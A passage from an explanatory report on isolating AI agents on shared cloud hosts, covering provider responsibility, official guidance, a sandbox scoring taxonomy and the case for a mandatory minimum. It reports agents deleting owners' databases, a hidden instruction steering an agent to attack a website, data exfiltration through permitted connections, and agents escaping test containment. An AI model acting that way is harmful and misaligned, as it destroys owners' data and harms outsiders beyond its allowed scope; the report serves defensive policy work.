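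| Neighbours (such as the law firm) | Little beyond their own service slowing down or stopping | Their choice of provider | Their data and service |

The law firm is in the weakest position because it can lose as much as the publisher but sees almost nothing. Only the developer can withhold a model. Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release. Once a model is on sale, its developer has much less say in what kind of machine a customer gives it.

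Anthropic also argues that the strength of isolation should depend on how well the user can judge what the agent is about to do. A programmer can usually read a command that deletes files, but the web editor probably can't. For users like her, the company wants an administrator to set an always-on boundary that she can't make exceptions to. This is good advice for an organisation with an administrator. At a small publisher, the web editor may be the nearest thing to one, so the product's default setting has to be the safe one.

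### Dividing the work between provider and customer

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides security tasks between the company and its customers. AWS runs everything from the host's operating system and hypervisor down to the building. The customer looks after the guest operating system and its security updates, the software installed on it, and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies. AWS calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. On AgentCore, for example, AWS creates and destroys a microVM for each session, while a publisher that rented an ordinary VM would have to maintain it.

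An AI operator does much of the customer's share of this work. If it skips a security update or leaves the firewall open after a test, the publisher is responsible, just as if an employee had done it.

The division works reasonably well for a breach between tenants if everyone knows where the boundary is. If the publisher and the law firm each rent a VM from AWS, and the publisher's agent breaks through the hypervisor, AWS was responsible for maintaining the component that failed. But suppose both are customers of a small hosting company that rents one large VM from AWS and gives each tenant a container in it. The hosting company is then AWS's customer, and it has to update the guest kernel that all 200 tenants share. The law firm may have signed up because its files would be "on AWS", but a much smaller company maintains the boundary that matters most.

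When an agent deletes its owner's data, the failure is usually on the customer's side, since the owner chose the software and gave it the password. Responsibility is less clear at the control plane. PocketOS could have kept its token somewhere safer, but only Railway could add a delay to deletions that programs request. Customers also sometimes get more help than the division of tasks suggests, as when AWS restored Grigorev's database even though he was responsible for the deletion.

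Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agent on a dedicated VM harms an outsider. Suppose a hidden instruction leads the publisher's agent to attack a bookseller's website. Everything AWS maintains works properly, so the failure is the publisher's. But the bookseller has no agreement with the publisher or AWS, and may see only a network address belonging to a cloud company. Hugging Face was in a similar position until OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. The cloud provider can trace the address to a customer and switch off the VM, so it may be best placed to stop the attack, even though AWS's division of responsibility leaves the machine's behaviour to the customer.

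In all these cases, the division settles who should maintain a component, but not who pays when it fails. That depends on the parties' contracts and the law that applies to them. The division doesn't include the developer of the agent's model. The publisher should therefore get its hosting company to state in writing, before anything goes wrong, who maintains the kernel under its agent, how soon the company would report a breach that began with another tenant, and what happens to the publisher's data if the company cuts off its machine after a complaint.

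### What official guidance asks for

Six security agencies in five countries published the most detailed official advice on 1 May 2026, according to a bulletin by CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells vendors and organisations that run agents to "apply isolation where possible". It tells them to separate high-risk agents from the rest and prevent every agent from changing its own logs.

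The agencies don't specify a container, a VM or any other boundary, and they don't mention tenants or shared machines. When they warn about poor separation between agents, their example is an attacker who moves from a customer-support agent to the billing agents within one organisation. A hosting company could put 200 customers' agents in containers on one kernel and claim, with some justification, to have followed the advice.

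The agencies are more exact about identity. They say developers should give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and organisations should keep a register of known agents and refuse access to any not on it. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges. Systems should check its permission at each request, because an approval given at start-up may be out of date by the time an attacker uses it.

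An AI operator that looks after a live shop is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The publisher's agent has root on a machine with customers' addresses, and nobody is awake at 3 a.m. to approve a restart. The agencies would presumably answer that the publisher has given its agent the wrong job. One of their examples supports that answer. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require reboots.

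The guidance doesn't bind the publisher. The agencies describe it as general, say it isn't legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. They tell each organisation to define in its own policies who is legally accountable for its agents. A large customer could make the guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly asked questions, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The question closest to tenancy was whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, but they didn't ask who else uses the hardware. The first project is limited to agents inside organisations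 and doesn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help the bookseller find out whose agent was attacking it.

The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples, not a rule. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, the centre has published a summary of the comments but has yet to write the project description. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper used "AI".)

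Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or use its user's, and suspects the answer is a mixture. The choice affects who gets blamed, as in the Kiro outage, where the agent reportedly had an engineer's permissions and Amazon blamed the user. If an agent has its own account, the logs can show that the agent acted, and its owner can cancel that account alone. The owner still needs a record of who instructed it.

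### The rule that Amazon dropped for health data

AWS once set its own tenancy rule for US health records. HIPAA, the US law that protects these records, treats cloud companies that handle them as "business associates". Its rules require a contract to ensure that the company safeguards the records, according to AWS's *HIPAA Compliance*. AWS's contract required customers to process health records on dedicated hosts or dedicated instances, which are VMs on hardware reserved for one customer, according to the HIPAA Journal. AWS removed this requirement in May 2017, according to its *Document revisions*. It did so by changing its own compliance programme, which suggests that the law required safeguards but not dedicated hardware.

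In *AWS HIPAA Program Update*, Friedman explained on the company's behalf that many customers had asked for the change, which let them use every type of VM that AWS offered, including cheaper ones, and build simpler networks. Neither Friedman nor AWS, in its shorter official notice, argued that sharing hardware had become safer.

The cost argument applies to AI operators at least as well as it did to hospitals. One of the newly permitted VM types was meant for programs that are busy only in bursts, and an AI operator that watches a website all day works that way.

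The argument from simplicity applies only in part. Some customers had kept health records in a separate private network because of the old rule, and Friedman said they could now merge it with their other network. An agent on the merged network might be able to reach systems that the old layout blocked. Friedman did advise customers to keep using the private network's security features. He also noted that companies serving several clients could now separate their clients more easily into different AWS accounts. Separate accounts would help the publisher more than separate hardware would, because they limit what an agent can delete with one login.

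Customer demand is the weakest reason to copy the move from dedicated to shared hardware when running agents. A hospital that gave up dedicated hardware took a slightly greater risk with its own patients' records, and it had to answer to those patients. A customer running an agent also puts other customers on the same host at risk, and nobody consulted them. In 2017, a hospital sharing a host had to worry about a hostile customer or a hijacked program. Now it may share the host with an agent that a stranger can talk into attacking.

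But every customer still had a separate VM after the 2017 change. The change is therefore a reasonable precedent for not requiring a dedicated host for every agent, but not for letting strangers' agents share a kernel.

### Whether buyers can compare sandboxes

If the publisher wanted to pay for better isolation, it would have trouble telling which product provides it. Anthropic's developer guide rates its own process sandbox "Good" and both gVisor and VMs "Excellent (with correct setup)". The qualifier rightly reflects the importance of configuration, but the equal ratings don't help a buyer choose between gVisor and a VM.

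A more systematic attempt appeared in March 2026. The developer georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records of what the agent did. Each layer gets a score for strength:

- 0 means that nothing enforces the limit.
- 1 means that the agent can ignore or get around it.
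- 2 means that separate software enforces it.
- 3 means that the operating system's kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4 means that the thing to be protected isn't there, as when a sandbox has no network connection, or that the processor enforces the separation, as with a microVM.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the owner can set the limit. The first version scores 26 products, and georgebuilds found none that covered all seven layers well. The agent platform E2B, for example, scores 4 for compute isolation but only 1 for credentials, because agents can read any passwords the owner passes in. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement is a strong VM with an open network and readable passwords, which gives a false sense of security. The losses at Anthropic, where data left through permitted connections, support this view.

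*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the scoring rules, treats any score based only on documents or source code as preliminary. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, writes that nearly every score was inferred from documentation. The article also tries to score the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July, but mostly fails because the public account it used called the environment "highly isolated" without naming a mechanism and didn't cover resource limits or files.

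Buyers can run a free test program inside a sandbox to check some of the claims. The program can't detect monitoring from outside the sandbox, and it can wrongly report that certain VMs provide no isolation.

The taxonomy hardly covers tenancy, which is a larger problem for anyone sharing a machine. Its checklist for buyers has eight questions on topics such as passwords, network access and audit trails, but none on who else uses the machine. The taxonomy mentions other tenants only as victims of an agent that uses too much memory or processor time. Its compute isolation score measures what separates the agent from its host, regardless of who else uses that host. An agent running directly on a computer that the publisher bought for it would therefore score 0, while an agent in an ordinary container on a machine shared with 199 strangers would score 2. A buyer who chose by that score would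 pick the container, even though it endangers more people.

The rules for combining scores can also mislead. Data theft counts as "addressed" if files, network and credentials each score at least 2 for strength. Claude Cowork would probably have met that standard even when PromptArmor got a document out of it, because the VM held only the chosen folders, a proxy limited its connections, and the user's passwords stayed outside. The second score would have hinted at the problem, since a list of permitted addresses earns 2 and inspection of each request earns 3, but the rule for data theft doesn't use that score.

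The *TechRadar* article adds that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as how quickly someone can cancel the agent's credentials, and that it doesn't measure how soon an alert reaches a person. The article reviews schemes from several other bodies, including NIST and the research institute RAND, and finds none that scores a single sandbox layer by layer. For now, a buyer can use the taxonomy to find a missing layer but shouldn't rely on it to choose between two products with high scores.

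### Should there be a mandatory minimum?

Products are hard to compare, which strengthens the case for a legal or contractual minimum. If buyers can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one, they will tend to buy the cheaper one, and vendors who spend money on isolation will lose sales to those who don't. Harm to neighbours is another reason for a minimum. On the illustrative figures used earlier, requiring a VM for each of 200 tenants would cost $12,000 a year per host and avoid about $197,000 of expected harm. NVIDIA already sets such a minimum in its workspace design, where every agent that runs code gets a VM.

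Opponents can reply that a rule naming a technology soon goes out of date. A model solved the hardest escapes in the Oxford and AISI test so soon that a regulation drafted in March 2026 around hardened containers could have been obsolete before it took effect, and companies that complied might have felt no need to do more. A rule about what tenants may share would last longer. A ban on sharing a kernel with strangers would still have been sound after that result, though somebody would still have to test whether the hypervisors were good enough.

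The main argument for letting deployers choose the containment level is that they know their own circumstances. The publisher knows what its agent does, what is on the machine and which losses it could bear. A uniform minimum would make the publisher pay $60 a year to protect neighbours even if it had none. The publisher might also focus its limited attention on passing an inspection when a password that gives access to less, or a tested backup, would do more good. A minimum level of isolation wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database or stopped the transfer from Cowork.

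This argument is convincing for a machine with one tenant, where the party that makes the choice bears most of the loss. It is much weaker for a shared host, because the publisher knows nothing about the law firm's files and wouldn't bear the loss if they leaked. It also depends on deployers making a choice, and many of them accept the product's default.

A minimum containment level is therefore easiest to justify where strangers share a machine and at least one of them runs an agent that can execute any program. A separate kernel for each tenant, with resource limits enforced from outside, would be a sensible start. But requirements can't depend only on whether tenants share a machine. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which shared no machine with them, so an agent told to practise attacks needs strict network limits even on its own hardware.

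Providers could introduce such a minimum fastest, by writing it into their terms as AWS did for health records. But they could also withdraw it if enough customers complained about the price, and a competitor could undercut them. A law would be harder to avoid but slower to correct. Coder's chief executive proposes something in between, modeled on nuclear power. Automatic controls would act first, followed by safety officers at each laboratory with the authority to shut a system down, and an outside body would set standards and audit both. Coder sells software in this field and might profit from such standards, but the order makes sense because a regulator can't respond to an agent within minutes.

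Auditors would need much more information than companies now publish. Anthropic has called for shared benchmarks and common disclosure norms. A duty to disclose would be less burdensome than a required minimum level of containment, and could come first. For each layer of a machine, the provider would state who shares it, who maintains it, and when someone independent last tested it. The law firm could then find out before signing the contract whether strangers' agents would run on the same kernel that handles its files.
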